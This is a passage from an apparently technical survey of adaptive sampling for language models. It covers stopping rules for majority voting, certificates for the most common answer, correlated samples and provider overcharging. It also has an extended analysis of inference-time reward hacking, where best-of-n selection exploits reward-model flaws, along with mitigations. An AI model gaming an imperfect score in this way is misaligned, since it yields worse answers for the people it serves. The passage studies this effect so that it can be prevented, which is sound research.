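| True split | Lead needed | Average votes | Chance of returning the minority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–10 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.2% |
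| 70–30 | 4 | 9.3 | 3.3% |
| 60–40 | 8 | 37 | 3.8% |
| 55–45 | 15 | 136 | 4.7% |

When the split is known to be 70–30, the lead needed to stop doesn't grow with the number of votes, so 20 to 16 is as convincing as 4 to 0. The Beta rule requires a larger lead as votes accumulate because the split is unknown, and 20 to 16 then suggests a close contest.

The last row also raises a doubt about requiring the same confidence on every prompt, because a fixed threshold uses the most samples where identifying the winner improves accuracy least. Suppose, for illustration, that each answer's share of the vote is also its chance of being correct. On the 55–45 prompt, a single sample is right 50.5% of the time, and 136 votes raise that to 54.5%. On the 90–10 prompt, going from one vote to an average of 2.4 raises accuracy from 82% to 89%. A rule that weighs accuracy gains against the compute they require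 would justify the second improvement long before the first.

### Why two counts are nearly enough

With more than two answers, the exact calculation has to consider every way of matching the answers to the places in the known shape, and eight answers allow 40,320 matchings. Huang and colleagues show that a sampler loses almost nothing by recording only the leader's votes, the runner-up's votes and the total for all other answers.

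To see why, consider the last explanation that the sampler has to rule out before it can be confident, namely that the top two answers have swapped places. Let their true probabilities be p₁ and p₂. Each vote for the leader makes the current order p₁/p₂ times as likely relative to the swapped order, and each vote for the runner-up undoes one such step. A vote for any other answer is equally likely under both orders, so it changes nothing. The average evidence per sample, on a logarithmic scale, is therefore

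(p₁ − p₂) × log(p₁/p₂),

and only the top two counts affect it. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed for very high confidence grows at the rate this formula implies, exactly as it does with the full calculation.

They checked the result by simulation with eight possible answers, the first four of which had probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Each table cell shows the average number of samples, then how often the rule found the true mode.

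| Target confidence | Full calculation | Top two counts | Leader's count only | Beta rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.95, 75.1% | 4.16, 76.0% | 4.30, 76.5% | 1.00, 50.4% |
| 95% | 12.05, 96.2% | 12.38, 96.4% | 13.92, 96.7% | 24.64, 99.5% |
| 99% | 18.13, 99.2% | 18.07, 99.2% | 22.43, 99.5% | 44.07, 100.0% |

With a 70% target, the Beta rule stops after one sample, because a single vote already gives it a confidence of 0.75, and it finds the mode only half the time. With a 95% target, it uses twice as many samples as it needs. The other rules have an advantage because they are given the true shape of the answer distribution, which a real sampler would not have.

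When the shape is uncertain, counting only the leader's votes can fail badly. Suppose the top two answers have probabilities of 51% and 10% on one kind of prompt, and 49% and 48% on another. A leader with about half the votes could be the top answer on the first kind or the second answer on the other, and telling 51% from 48% takes a very large number of votes. The runner-up's count quickly distinguishes the two kinds of prompt. Tracking both counts is no longer always as good as the full calculation, but Huang and colleagues prove that at very high confidence it still needs fewer samples than the best rule that uses no prior.

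In a more realistic test, they took the possible shapes from 70% of the questions in a dataset and applied the rule to the rest. On CommonsenseQA, a set of easy multiple-choice questions, with a target of 95%:

| Model | Samples, learned shapes | Samples, Beta rule | Answers correct, learned shapes | Answers correct, Beta rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 1.00 | 5.28 | 86.3% | 87.2% |
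| GPT-4o mini | 1.00 | 5.10 | 85.5% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 4.58 | 7.55 | 88.6% | 90.4% |

For the first two models, the rule always stops after one sample. Averaged over questions, their first answer is the mode more than 95% of the time, which meets the target without a vote. The errors fall on the few questions where a model's answers vary. Voting is meant to help on those questions, so a developer who wants that benefit has to set a higher target. With a 99% target, the rule used 6.2 samples with Qwen and answered 88.1% of questions correctly, compared with 8.0 samples and 87.6% for the Beta rule.

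Huang and colleagues note that the method has nothing to learn from in a completely new domain, and that its behavior with a biased prior is an open question.

### Guarantees that survive repeated looks

A developer who wants a firm limit on errors for every prompt, including those where the vote is close, needs an anytime-valid rule. Anand Jain and colleagues published one in 2022 that is closely related to the Beta rule, and *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) restates it for language models. It uses the same integral as the Beta rule but a stricter test. With two possible answers and a 5% error limit, a unanimous vote has to reach 8 to 0 instead of 4 to 0. The test gets stricter as the number of possible answers grows, reaching 12 to 0 for eleven answers, so the developer must know that number in advance, which nobody does for an open-ended question.

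The Martingale Majority Certificate, which Cordero-Encinar and Duncan proposed in 2025, avoids the problem by testing whether one answer has more than half of all votes. It works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and before each sample stakes half her money, at even odds, that the next vote will go to a named answer. If that answer's true share is at most one half, the bets are fair or worse, so her money doesn't grow on average. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 shows that her chance of reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, no matter how long she plays. If she reaches $20, which would take at least eight wins (eight in a row would bring her to $25.63), the sampler can stop and declare a majority with an error of at most 5%. The actual certificate averages over many possible strengths of majority instead of fixing one stake.

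This protection requires more votes when the split is close. With a 55–45 split, even if she bets the best stake, a tenth of her money, she needs about 600 votes to reach $20 at the typical rate of growth. A sampler that knew the split in advance needed 136.

The larger limitation is that an answer can be the mode without a majority. If one answer has 40% of the votes and sixty others have 1% each, the winner is obvious, but a bet on a majority loses money. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, built a certificate for this situation. It applies to an answer that the developer names before the counted votes begin, and it has three parts:

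1. A series of bets against the runner-up. The gambler's money grows when the named answer appears, shrinks when the runner-up appears and stays the same otherwise.
2. A lower limit on the named answer's true probability, valid at every number of samples at once.
3. An upper limit on the probability of any answer that hasn't appeared yet.

Let ε be the permitted probability of error. Sampling stops when the gambler's money reaches 3/ε dollars and the lower limit in part 2 exceeds the upper limit in part 3. Each of the three parts can fail with probability at most ε/3, so the total probability of error is at most ε. If ε is 5%, the gambler has to turn $1 into $60.

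Part 3 removes the need to know how many answers are possible. An answer with probability u stays unseen for t samples with probability (1 − u)ᵗ, and at most 1/u answers can have a probability of u or more, so the chance that any of them stays unseen is at most (1 − u)ᵗ/u. The upper limit on an unseen answer's probability is the smallest u for which this bound is at most ε/3. With a 5% error limit, the upper limit is 35% after 12 samples and 6.6% after 100. The most probable answer could therefore easily still be unseen early on, but this becomes unlikely as sampling continues.

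In a simulation that Ota and colleagues designed to resemble a language model's answers, their method certified the mode in 93.2% of runs within 512 samples, after 234 on average. The majority certificate succeeded in at most 0.2% of runs, even with 2,048 samples. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, where one open model gave about 250 different answers per problem, their method succeeded about twice as often as the majority certificate with 1,024 samples. The two performed almost equally on emergency-room decisions, where answers were concentrated, and certification succeeded for one model at least 98% of the time after about 12 samples.

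They also tried to make the method fail by naming the runner-up answer as the target. The method wrongly certified that answer at most 5.2% of the time on one combination of model and dataset, and at most 1.2% on the others. These rates are consistent with the 5% limit, allowing for chance variation.

Having to name the answer first is inconvenient, because the votes are normally what show which answer is most common. One solution is to draw a few pilot samples, name their most common answer, and leave those samples out of the count. Certifying whichever answer is leading would require a further correction, and Ota and colleagues leave open whether the method would stay as fast.

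### Stopping a vote while the answers are still being written

All these rules draw complete answers one at a time. Modern reasoning models write thousands of words before they answer, and a system may run hundreds of these reasoning chains, or traces, at once. *MARS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) stops a vote among traces while they are still running. Every 2,048 tokens, the system copies each unfinished trace and adds a short instruction to the copy telling the model to stop thinking and answer. It records that provisional answer and lets the original trace continue.

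Provisional votes can change, so a lead alone does not justify stopping. MARS estimates the chance that each running trace will end with a different answer, then assumes that any switches go as badly as possible for the leading answer. A trace that leaves the leader reduces the lead by two votes, because it may join the challenger. A trace that leaves a third answer reduces the lead by one, and a trace that leaves the challenger increases it by one. MARS applies the same test to a hypothetical challenger that starts with no votes, in case a new answer emerges late.

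Suppose 512 traces give 300 votes to the leader, 150 to its closest challenger and 62 to other answers. 100 of the leader's traces and 50 of the challenger's are still running, each with a 20% chance of switching, and all 62 others are running with a 50% chance. The expected worst-case loss is 2 × 20 − 10 + 31 = 61 votes, well below the lead of 150. To give a guarantee, the rule adds an allowance for bad luck, which is about 63 votes for a 5% risk and 212 running traces. The total would be about 124 votes, still less than the lead.

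The early answer is guaranteed to match the full vote with the chosen probability only if the method uses the true switching probabilities and traces switch independently of one another. The version that Chen and colleagues tested has neither the allowance nor the guarantee. For each problem, it runs 16 traces to the end and estimates switching from them, using features such as how often a trace has changed its answer. It also relaxes the worst-case assumption to fit what those traces did.

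They tested it with three reasoning models on three competition-mathematics sets of 30 problems each. Compared with running all 512 traces to the end, it saved 25% to 47% of tokens, and accuracy changed by between −0.6 and +0.8 percentage points. When added to DeepConf Online, a method that cuts off low-confidence traces, it saved another 14% to 29%. These figures leave out the tokens in the provisional answers, but including them would change the figures little, since they add at most 50 tokens for every 2,048. More important, the main comparison doesn't include a baseline with fewer traces. If 300 traces would have given the same accuracy as 512, a developer could save 41% of the tokens without a stopping rule.

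The tests show that an answer with a stable lead can still be wrong. On one problem, 89% of the traces at first favored a wrong answer, and the correct answer overtook it only later. Parallel-Probe stops once the leading answer has stayed the same for several checks, so it returns the wrong answer in cases like this. With settings that Chen and colleagues adapted to their less frequent checks, it saved 20% to 51% of tokens but lost 6 to 45 percentage points of accuracy. With its original settings, it kept its accuracy but saved at most 4% of tokens.

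### When the most common answer is wrong

Even a stopping rule that always finds the most common answer will be wrong when that answer is wrong. Komiyama and colleagues estimate that unlimited voting would answer 90.0% of the AIME 2025 competition problems correctly with GPT-OSS-20B, and 73.0% with a smaller Nvidia model. No stopping rule for these votes can be expected to exceed those percentages by finding the most common answer more reliably. A vote that mixed the two models reached 93.3%, because mixing changes which answer is most common.

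Voting lowers accuracy on prompts where the model's most likely answer is wrong. In the 55–45 example, if the 45% answer is correct, a single sample is right 45% of the time, the Beta rule 28.1% and a full vote of 40 samples 26.5%. Voting improves overall accuracy only because, on most benchmarks, the most likely answer is right more often than it is wrong.

This also explains why a rule can find the mode less often and still answer more questions correctly. On CommonsenseQA, Huang and colleagues found that the mode was correct 87.6% of the time, while the correct answer was among the top two 93.3% of the time. A search that stops early sometimes returns the runner-up, which is sometimes right. A developer can't rely on this luck, since the votes alone don't show for which prompts the most common answer is wrong. Agreement between samples is weakest as evidence of correctness where a model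 has learned a common misconception, because it will then consistently repeat the same mistake. For an emergency-room decision, a certificate from Ota and colleagues' method establishes what the model would usually recommend, but a doctor still has to decide whether the recommendation is sound.

### Samples that share a beginning

The guarantees assume that votes are independent. Separate samples from the same prompt are independent, but some systems save computation by writing the start of a solution once and branching from it. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) shows that when samples share a start in this way, a certificate supports a narrower claim than it seems to.

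For example, suppose a model opens with one of two plans, equally often. After the first plan, 80% of its answers are "42", and after the second, 10% are. Overall, "42" gets 45% of the answers, which is not a majority. If all the branches in a search share one opening plan, half of all searches will start from the first plan. In those searches, a well-designed series of bets will eventually certify a majority for "42", even with a 5% error limit. That majority exists only among answers that follow the first plan. More branches can't correct the error, because they only add evidence about the same plan.

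If ρ is the correlation between votes, then n votes from one shared start estimate the model's overall average only as precisely as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. However large n becomes, this never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand branches are worth fewer than ten independent samples.

Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe measured the correlation that arises when someone pools votes from many prompts to judge a model's reliability. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 150 problems from past AIME competitions and drew 30 samples for each. They used ten samples to pick an answer and the other 20 to test whether it had a majority. The correlation was 0.48, so extra samples from the same problem added little information about the model's average performance. They did not measure the related correlation between branches of a shared solution, so its size in real systems is unknown.

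The test certified a majority on 24% of the problems, and on each of these the named answer did have a majority of the 20 test votes. But these certificates don't show that the model is dependable on such problems in general. Averaged over all the problems, the named answer received only 42.5% of the votes, and the most common answer was correct on 38% of the problems. A test of general dependability has to treat each problem as one piece of evidence. If only the total number of samples is limited, the most informative plan is to draw one sample from each of as many problems as possible.

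### When the provider profits from a longer search

The company that runs the stopping rule often charges by the amount of text its model generates. Qiu and colleagues studied a provider that promises to follow a published rule and shows the customer every answer. They found that a dishonest provider can draw more samples than the rule requires and present a record in which each one looks necessary. An auditor who knows the model's true answer probabilities, and who accepts a 10% chance of accusing an honest provider, can't reliably detect this from a single record.

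They simulated the overcharging with the Beta rule at its usual threshold of 0.95.

| Model | Grade-school problems (GSM8K): median and mean extra samples | AIME problems: median and mean extra samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 and 13.5 | 5 and 101.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 and 6.0 | 3 and 82.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0 and 3.1 | 3 and 69.6 |

Most customers would lose little or nothing, but a few would pay for hundreds or thousands of unnecessary samples. The simulation allowed up to 5,000 extra samples per question. The worst cases are close votes, where an honest search would also be long, which makes overcharging harder to detect. A contract that capped the bill at 40 samples, the limit Aggarwal and colleagues used for reasoning tasks, would prevent these extreme charges, and the 55–45 example suggests that it would reduce accuracy only slightly.

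Qiu and colleagues expect repeated overcharging to be harder to hide, because an auditor can combine evidence from many questions. For models with public weights, secure hardware or cryptographic proofs could confirm that the provider ran the computation honestly, but they consider such checks difficult or even impossible for proprietary models. A customer can avoid this kind of overcharging by drawing the samples separately and applying the stopping rule on their own computer, because the provider then doesn't decide when sampling stops.

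## Imperfect scores and the point where more samples hurt

A reward model, like a vote, can favor a wrong answer. Choosing the highest score from a larger pool selects more strongly for both quality and the reward model's errors. Beyond some number of samples, the effect of the errors can outweigh the gain in quality, so that drawing more samples makes the chosen answer worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use "overoptimization" to mean selecting so hard on a reward model's score that true quality falls. To study it without paying people for every judgment, they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges to supply the labels. They could then compare the score a system maximized with the gold score of its outputs. Overoptimization occurred with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn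 higher scores. Larger language models performed better overall but overoptimized by about the same amount as smaller ones. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) cites later reports of the same problem, including Stroebl and colleagues (2024).

### Quality at each percentile

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) and *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao et al., 2026) reduce the question of when more samples hurt to a single curve. The curve, Q(u), is the average true quality of candidates whose score is at percentile u, where u runs from 0 to 1. If the scores rank candidates perfectly by true quality, Q never falls as u rises.

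The best of n candidates is below percentile u only if all n are, which has probability uⁿ. The winner's percentile therefore has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average true quality under best-of-n is

V(n) = ∫ from 0 to 1 of Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

As n grows, more of the winners come from the highest scores. With 64 candidates, nearly half of all winners come from the top 1% of scores.

Suppose a candidate's true quality equals its reward-score percentile, written as a fraction, except that candidates in the top 1% score well only because of a flaw in the reward model and are worthless. The expected true quality of the highest-scoring of n candidates is then n/(n + 1) × 0.99ⁿ⁺¹.

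| Samples | Average percentile of the winner | Chance that the winner is worthless | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 4% | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 26% | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 63% | 0.36 |

Quality peaks at nine or ten samples, and with 69 or more, best-of-n does worse than a single random answer. Yet this reward model ranks 98% of random pairs correctly, so it would score very well on an ordinary accuracy test.

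The same reasoning gives the value of one more sample. A new sample matters only if it beats the current best. It carries the winner past percentile u when the current best is below u and the new sample is above it, which has probability uⁿ(1 − u). So

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫ from 0 to 1 of uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u),

where dQ(u) is the change in quality at percentile u. The weight is greatest at u = n/(n + 1). After ten samples, the next one's value depends mostly on how quality changes around the 91st percentile, and after 99 samples, around the 99th. A flaw in the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until the budget approaches 1,000.

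### Which errors make a high score misleading

Suppose the score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, and quality has an upper limit. A very high score could then come from a good answer with a large error or from a bad answer with a slightly larger error. The tail of the error distribution determines how much less likely the larger error is.

If answers are equally likely to be right (quality 1) or wrong (quality 0), and p is the density of the error in the score, the odds that an answer with score s is right are p(s − 1)/p(s). The table compares normal (Gaussian), Laplace and Student's t errors, all with a scale of 1. The Laplace density falls by a constant factor for each point away from zero, and the Student's t, with three degrees of freedom, has heavy tails.

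| Score | Chance of being right, Gaussian | Laplace | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

Gui and colleagues prove the general version for any quality with an upper limit. With Gaussian errors, best-of-n keeps improving toward the highest possible quality, but very slowly. With Laplace errors, it levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, extreme scores carry almost no information about quality, so the average quality of best-of-n eventually returns to that of a single random answer. If best-of-n ever beats that average, some finite number of samples is best. In the right-or-wrong example, that number is 11 for three degrees of freedom and 22 to 24 for five.

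A better reward model may only delay the point where more samples lower quality. In simulations with very heavy tails, raising the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak in quality from 12 samples to 32. Even if heavy-tailed errors are rare, quality eventually returns to the average as samples increase, so a test with a finite number of samples can't rule out a later decline.

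All this assumes that scoring errors have the same distribution for right and wrong answers. Suppose instead that the errors are Gaussian, but right answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. An answer that scores 2 then has a 67% chance of being right, but one that scores 3 has a 45% chance, and one that scores 5 has only a 1.5% chance. With enough samples, best-of-n almost always returns a wrong answer. Gui and colleagues simulated a similar case in which quality fell after 32 samples, although the scores ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

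### Stopping when the gain turns negative

A developer with true-quality labels for some candidates can estimate V(n) directly. If each test prompt has 256 labeled candidates, averaging over all subsets of size n gives the quality of best-of-n for every n up to 256. The rule is to stop at the first n where the estimated gain from another sample is zero or negative. This rule sets one limit in advance for a whole task, whereas the earlier rules respond to each prompt's scores.

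Gui and colleagues prove that this limit is the best one if Q has a single peak, meaning that quality rises with the score up to some percentile and falls after it. A new sample improves quality when it moves the winner up the rising part of the curve and reduces quality when it moves the winner down the falling part. As n grows, the falling part gets more weight relative to the rising part because it lies at higher percentiles, so once the losses outweigh the gains, they continue to do so for every larger n.

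If accuracy has more than one peak as the number of samples grows, the rule can stop far too soon. Suppose that, when candidates are ranked by score, the bottom half are wrong, those between the 50th and 80th percentiles are right, those between the 80th and 98th are plausible mistakes, and the top 2% are right. Best-of-n is then right 45% of the time with 3 samples, where the rule would stop, 28% with 12, and 87% with 100.

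This example also disproves a theorem as Khalaf and colleagues state it. They claim that, for any bounded measure of quality, the average true quality under best-of-n has at most one turning point, but here it has two. Gui and colleagues' requirement of a single peak therefore excludes some cases. They add that averaging over easy and hard prompts can produce several peaks even if each prompt's curve has only one.

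### How often real reward models fail

In one experiment by Gui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems and 1,319 grade-school problems. Four reward models scored the answers. When the reward models received both the question and the answer, none of the eight combinations of reward model and problem set showed a statistically clear fall by 256 samples.

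When the experimenters left out the question, accuracy on the competition problems with one reward model, Tulu-3 8B, peaked at 4 samples and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. The missing question may not be the cause, because the clear fall disappeared when the experimenters put a placeholder in its place and kept the usual chat format.

A broader test used PPE, a public collection with 32 answers per prompt from four language models released in 2024. It covered 13 reward models on five tasks, or 65 combinations. For each combination, Gui and colleagues computed the tail excess, which is the average accuracy of the top-scoring eighth of answers minus the average accuracy of all answers. It was negative in only six combinations, all on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems.

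| Reward model on MBPP+ | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess (percentage points) | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 32 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

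Only Eurus-7B had a statistically clear rise and fall in accuracy. For the last four reward models, even a second sample lowered accuracy. All six reward models were poor overall, ranking pairs of programs about as well as a coin flip or worse. Pairwise accuracy was almost as good as the tail excess at predicting where a limit on n would help, and the difference could be due to chance.

The wrong programs with top scores were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and they were more likely to run without syntax errors and to include documentation. This fits a reward model that gives points for presentation, though Gui and colleagues warn that these correlations don't establish a cause.

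A sample limit chosen using half the prompts raised accuracy on the other half by 9.2 percentage points in the six bad combinations, compared with always using 32 samples. Over all 65 combinations, the gain was 0.85 points. The right limit also depends on which model writes the answers. The tail excess of Eurus-7B was +13.0 points for programs written by Llama 3 8B and −12.7 points for programs written by Claude 3 Haiku.

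These results suggest that overoptimization is uncommon at moderate budgets, but they provide little evidence about large ones. With 32 samples, a flaw in the top 0.1% of scores affects only 3% of selected answers. An older reward model can also fail on tasks where these did not. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used a reward model called OASST to choose among answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On grade-school problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

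### What a threshold does to selection pressure

Best-of-n selects harder with every added sample. A rule that accepts the first score above a fixed percentile τ does not, because the accepted candidate is equally likely to come from anywhere between τ and 1, whether it was the first draw or the thousandth. Its average true quality is the average of Q over that top band:

A(τ) = [∫ from τ to 1 of Q(u) du] / (1 − τ).

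The tail excess therefore equals a threshold rule's gain over a single random answer. In the six bad combinations, accepting the first program that scored in the top eighth would have been worse than accepting the first program sampled.

A threshold does better than best-of-n when the scores are wrong only at the very top. A threshold of 0.9 takes 10 draws on average and returns an average percentile of 0.95. In the example where the top 1% of candidates are worthless, the candidates it returns have an average true quality of 0.85. Best-of-n needs 19 samples to reach the same average percentile. It then returns a worthless candidate 17% of the time, compared with 10% for the threshold, and its average true quality is 0.78.

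Raising the threshold helps only while outputs scoring above it have a higher average quality than outputs scoring exactly at it. In the example, the two averages are equal at a threshold of 0.859, which gives the highest true quality any threshold can achieve, also 0.859.

A reservation value computed from the score alone can overshoot this point. With a cost of 0.005 per draw, the reservation value is 0.9. If the cost falls to 0.00005, it rises to 0.99, and every candidate the sampler accepts is worthless. When the score is imperfect, lowering the cost per draw can therefore make a cost-based stopping rule perform worse. A developer can prevent this by capping the threshold at the highest percentile where the score still identifies good candidates in labeled data.

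AI-safety researchers call a system a quantilizer if it picks at random from the top fraction of an ordinary distribution instead of picking the maximum. Accepting the first score above τ does this. If a share h of the model's answers are harmful, the chance of returning a harmful one is at most h/(1 − τ), a guarantee that needs no assumption about the reward model. With one harmful answer in 1,000 and a threshold of 0.9, the risk can't exceed 1%, however long the search lasts. Under best-of-n, the worst-case risk is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ, which is 1% at 10 samples but 63% at 1,000.

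### When wrong answers pass the test

A verifier with false passes works like a threshold rule. Suppose it passes every correct answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the model answers correctly with probability p. A single draw is correct and passes with probability p, and is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)f. The first candidate to pass is therefore correct with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

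The budget doesn't appear in the formula. More draws make it likelier that something passes, but they don't make a passing answer more trustworthy. With f = 0.05:

| Chance that one attempt is correct | Chance that the first pass is correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 17% |

If f is the share of wrong answers that the verifier passes, a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 1/f, or 20 here. A passing answer is then about 95% likely to be correct if the odds started at 1 to 1, but only 17% likely if they started at 1 to 99. For passing answers to be 95% reliable on the hardest of these prompts, the verifier could pass only about one wrong answer in 1,900. A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, but running the same tests twice adds nothing. Two independent checks, each with f = 0.05, multiply the odds by 400 and raise the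 17% to 80%.

The budget doesn't affect the reliability of passing answers for a single prompt, but it does across a collection of prompts. Suppose half the prompts have a 50% chance of success per attempt and half have a 1% chance, again with f = 0.05. With one attempt each, most passing answers come from the easy prompts, and 87% of passing answers are correct. With unlimited attempts, every prompt eventually gets a passing answer, and only 56% of them are correct.

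If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and returning nothing is neutral, the best limit in this example is four attempts, even if sampling is free. That limit gives an average net value of 0.36 per prompt, compared with 0.12 with no limit. After four failures, the prompt is probably one of the hard ones, where a pass is more likely to be false than true.

### Is tuned best-of-n good enough?

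If a developer can choose n well, best-of-n may not need replacing, depending on how one measures quality. Huang, Block and colleagues measure success by expected true quality, and the reward model's error by its average squared error, ε², on ordinary answers from the language model. Best-of-n can make any answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample, so the average squared error on selected answers is at most nε². This allows a typical error of up to √n × ε.

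A small n misses good answers, but this error grows as n increases. In the worst case, even the best choice of n leaves a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), while another method can reduce it to one proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, these shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms. Huang, Block and colleagues also prove that tuned best-of-n matches the better rate when no answer is much more likely under the ideal system than under the model being sampled.

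Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to using squared error to measure how accurate the scores are. They argue that, outside tasks with right and wrong answers, nobody observes a numerical true quality, only the pairwise preferences that reward models learn from. Multiplying all the scores by ten also changes the squared error, even though the same candidate still wins.

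They therefore measure success by win rate, the chance that a judge prefers the selected answer to an ordinary one, and the reward model's error by how often it misranks a random pair of answers. Under these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, and the method that Huang, Block and colleagues recommend can be arbitrarily worse. The two papers' results don't contradict each other, because they concern different goals.

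A selection method can have a high win rate and still lower average quality. If it makes 98 answers in 100 better by one point and the other two worse by 100 points, its win rate is 98%, but average quality falls by about one point. Win rate is a reasonable goal for a chatbot that writes birthday greetings. For one that recommends drug doses, the two very bad answers matter more, so the case against best-of-n is stronger. When answers are simply right or wrong, the two measures agree, and tuned best-of-n is optimal under both. Both papers also find that best-of-n can overoptimize when n is too large.

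### Selecting more cautiously

HedgeTune, the method of Khalaf and colleagues, keeps best-of-n and tunes n. It takes a set of candidates with scores and true-quality labels, converts the scores to percentiles, and finds the n at which the slope of V(n) is zero. The labels can come from a stronger judge that is impractical to run on every candidate. The search relies on V(n) having only one turning point, so in the earlier example with two peaks it could return the worst n instead of the best.

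The same procedure can tune soft best-of-n, which samples n candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. With a moderate λ, a suspiciously high score makes a candidate more likely to be picked but doesn't guarantee it.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 summaries of one post, with scores that matched true quality except in the top few percent, where higher scores meant lower quality. When the mismatch covered the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n with about 50 or more samples. In a second test, they trained small reward models on labels from a larger one, sometimes with a quarter of the labels flipped. With some of these reward models, favoring higher scores lowered true quality from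 the start, so the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the score.

Soft best-of-n still generates every candidate. In the PPE tests, a rank-based version gained 9.2 percentage points on the six bad combinations, the same gain as limiting n, but it needed all 32 samples. A developer who can tune either one would save computation by limiting n.

Pessimistic selection instead assumes that unusually high scores may be mistaken. The algorithm of Huang, Block and colleagues, InferenceTimePessimism, works in two stages:

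1. Draw a pool of candidates and use their scores to find the floor λ at which E[max(score − λ, 0)] = β, where β sets the degree of caution. This is the equation for the reservation value, with β in place of the cost of a draw.
2. Draw new candidates one at a time. Reject any that score below the floor, and accept the others with probability (score − λ)/(maximum score − λ). If none succeeds within the budget, return one further random draw.

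A candidate halfway between the floor and the maximum has a 50% chance of acceptance. β controls the selection pressure, so a larger budget doesn't increase it. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that for any fixed β, the algorithm's quality won't fall below a certain level, however many samples it draws. The best β depends on the reward model's error and on how often the model produces good answers, neither of which the developer usually knows.

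The table applies each method to the example with a worthless top 1%, using percentiles as scores and the best setting for each.

| Method | Setting | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-n, very large pool | λ = 10.5 | 0.81 |
| Best-of-n | n = 9 or 10 | 0.81 |
| InferenceTimePessimism | floor at 0.76 | 0.84 |
| First score above a threshold | τ = 0.859 | 0.86 |

A different Q would change the ranking of these methods. Tuning at all matters more than which method is used, since best-of-100 scores 0.36 here. A developer who knew Q could do better than any of these methods by ranking candidates on Q(u) instead of u, which here means ignoring the top 1%. But estimating Q at the top takes many labels, because only one candidate in 100 falls there.

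Yu and colleagues look for suspicious candidates one by one. They train a small network on ordinary answers, without quality labels, to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from each candidate's score and choose the candidate with the highest result. They trained the network only on grade-school problems and compared three ways of choosing among up to 512 answers.

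| Task | Score alone: peak, then at 512 | Score minus penalty: peak, then at 512 | Penalty alone: peak, then at 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the fall on all three tasks, but on two of them the system did best when it ignored the reward model's score and returned the most typical answer. The penalty's success on those two partly reflects how poor the score was, and a developer in that position would gain more from replacing the reward model than from adjusting when to stop.

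## Latency, batches and budgets shared across prompts

A sampler that draws one candidate at a time can stop as soon as it has a good one, but the user waits for each candidate in turn. In the earlier example with uniform scores and a penalty of 0.005 per draw, the sampler needs 10 draws on average. If each candidate takes five seconds to generate, the average search takes 50 seconds, and about one in eight takes more than 100 seconds. Best-of-19 has the same average score, 0.95. If the server can generate all 19 candidates in parallel, the user waits about five seconds, but the server generates nearly twice as many candidates on average.

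A batch usually takes somewhat longer than a single answer because it ends only when its longest candidate does, and on a full server some candidates have to queue. Even so, Jacobson and colleagues think that doubling the wait to halve the computation is rarely worthwhile in a system that answers users live. One compromise is to draw several candidates at once and use their scores to decide whether to draw another batch.

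### A reservation value for each batch

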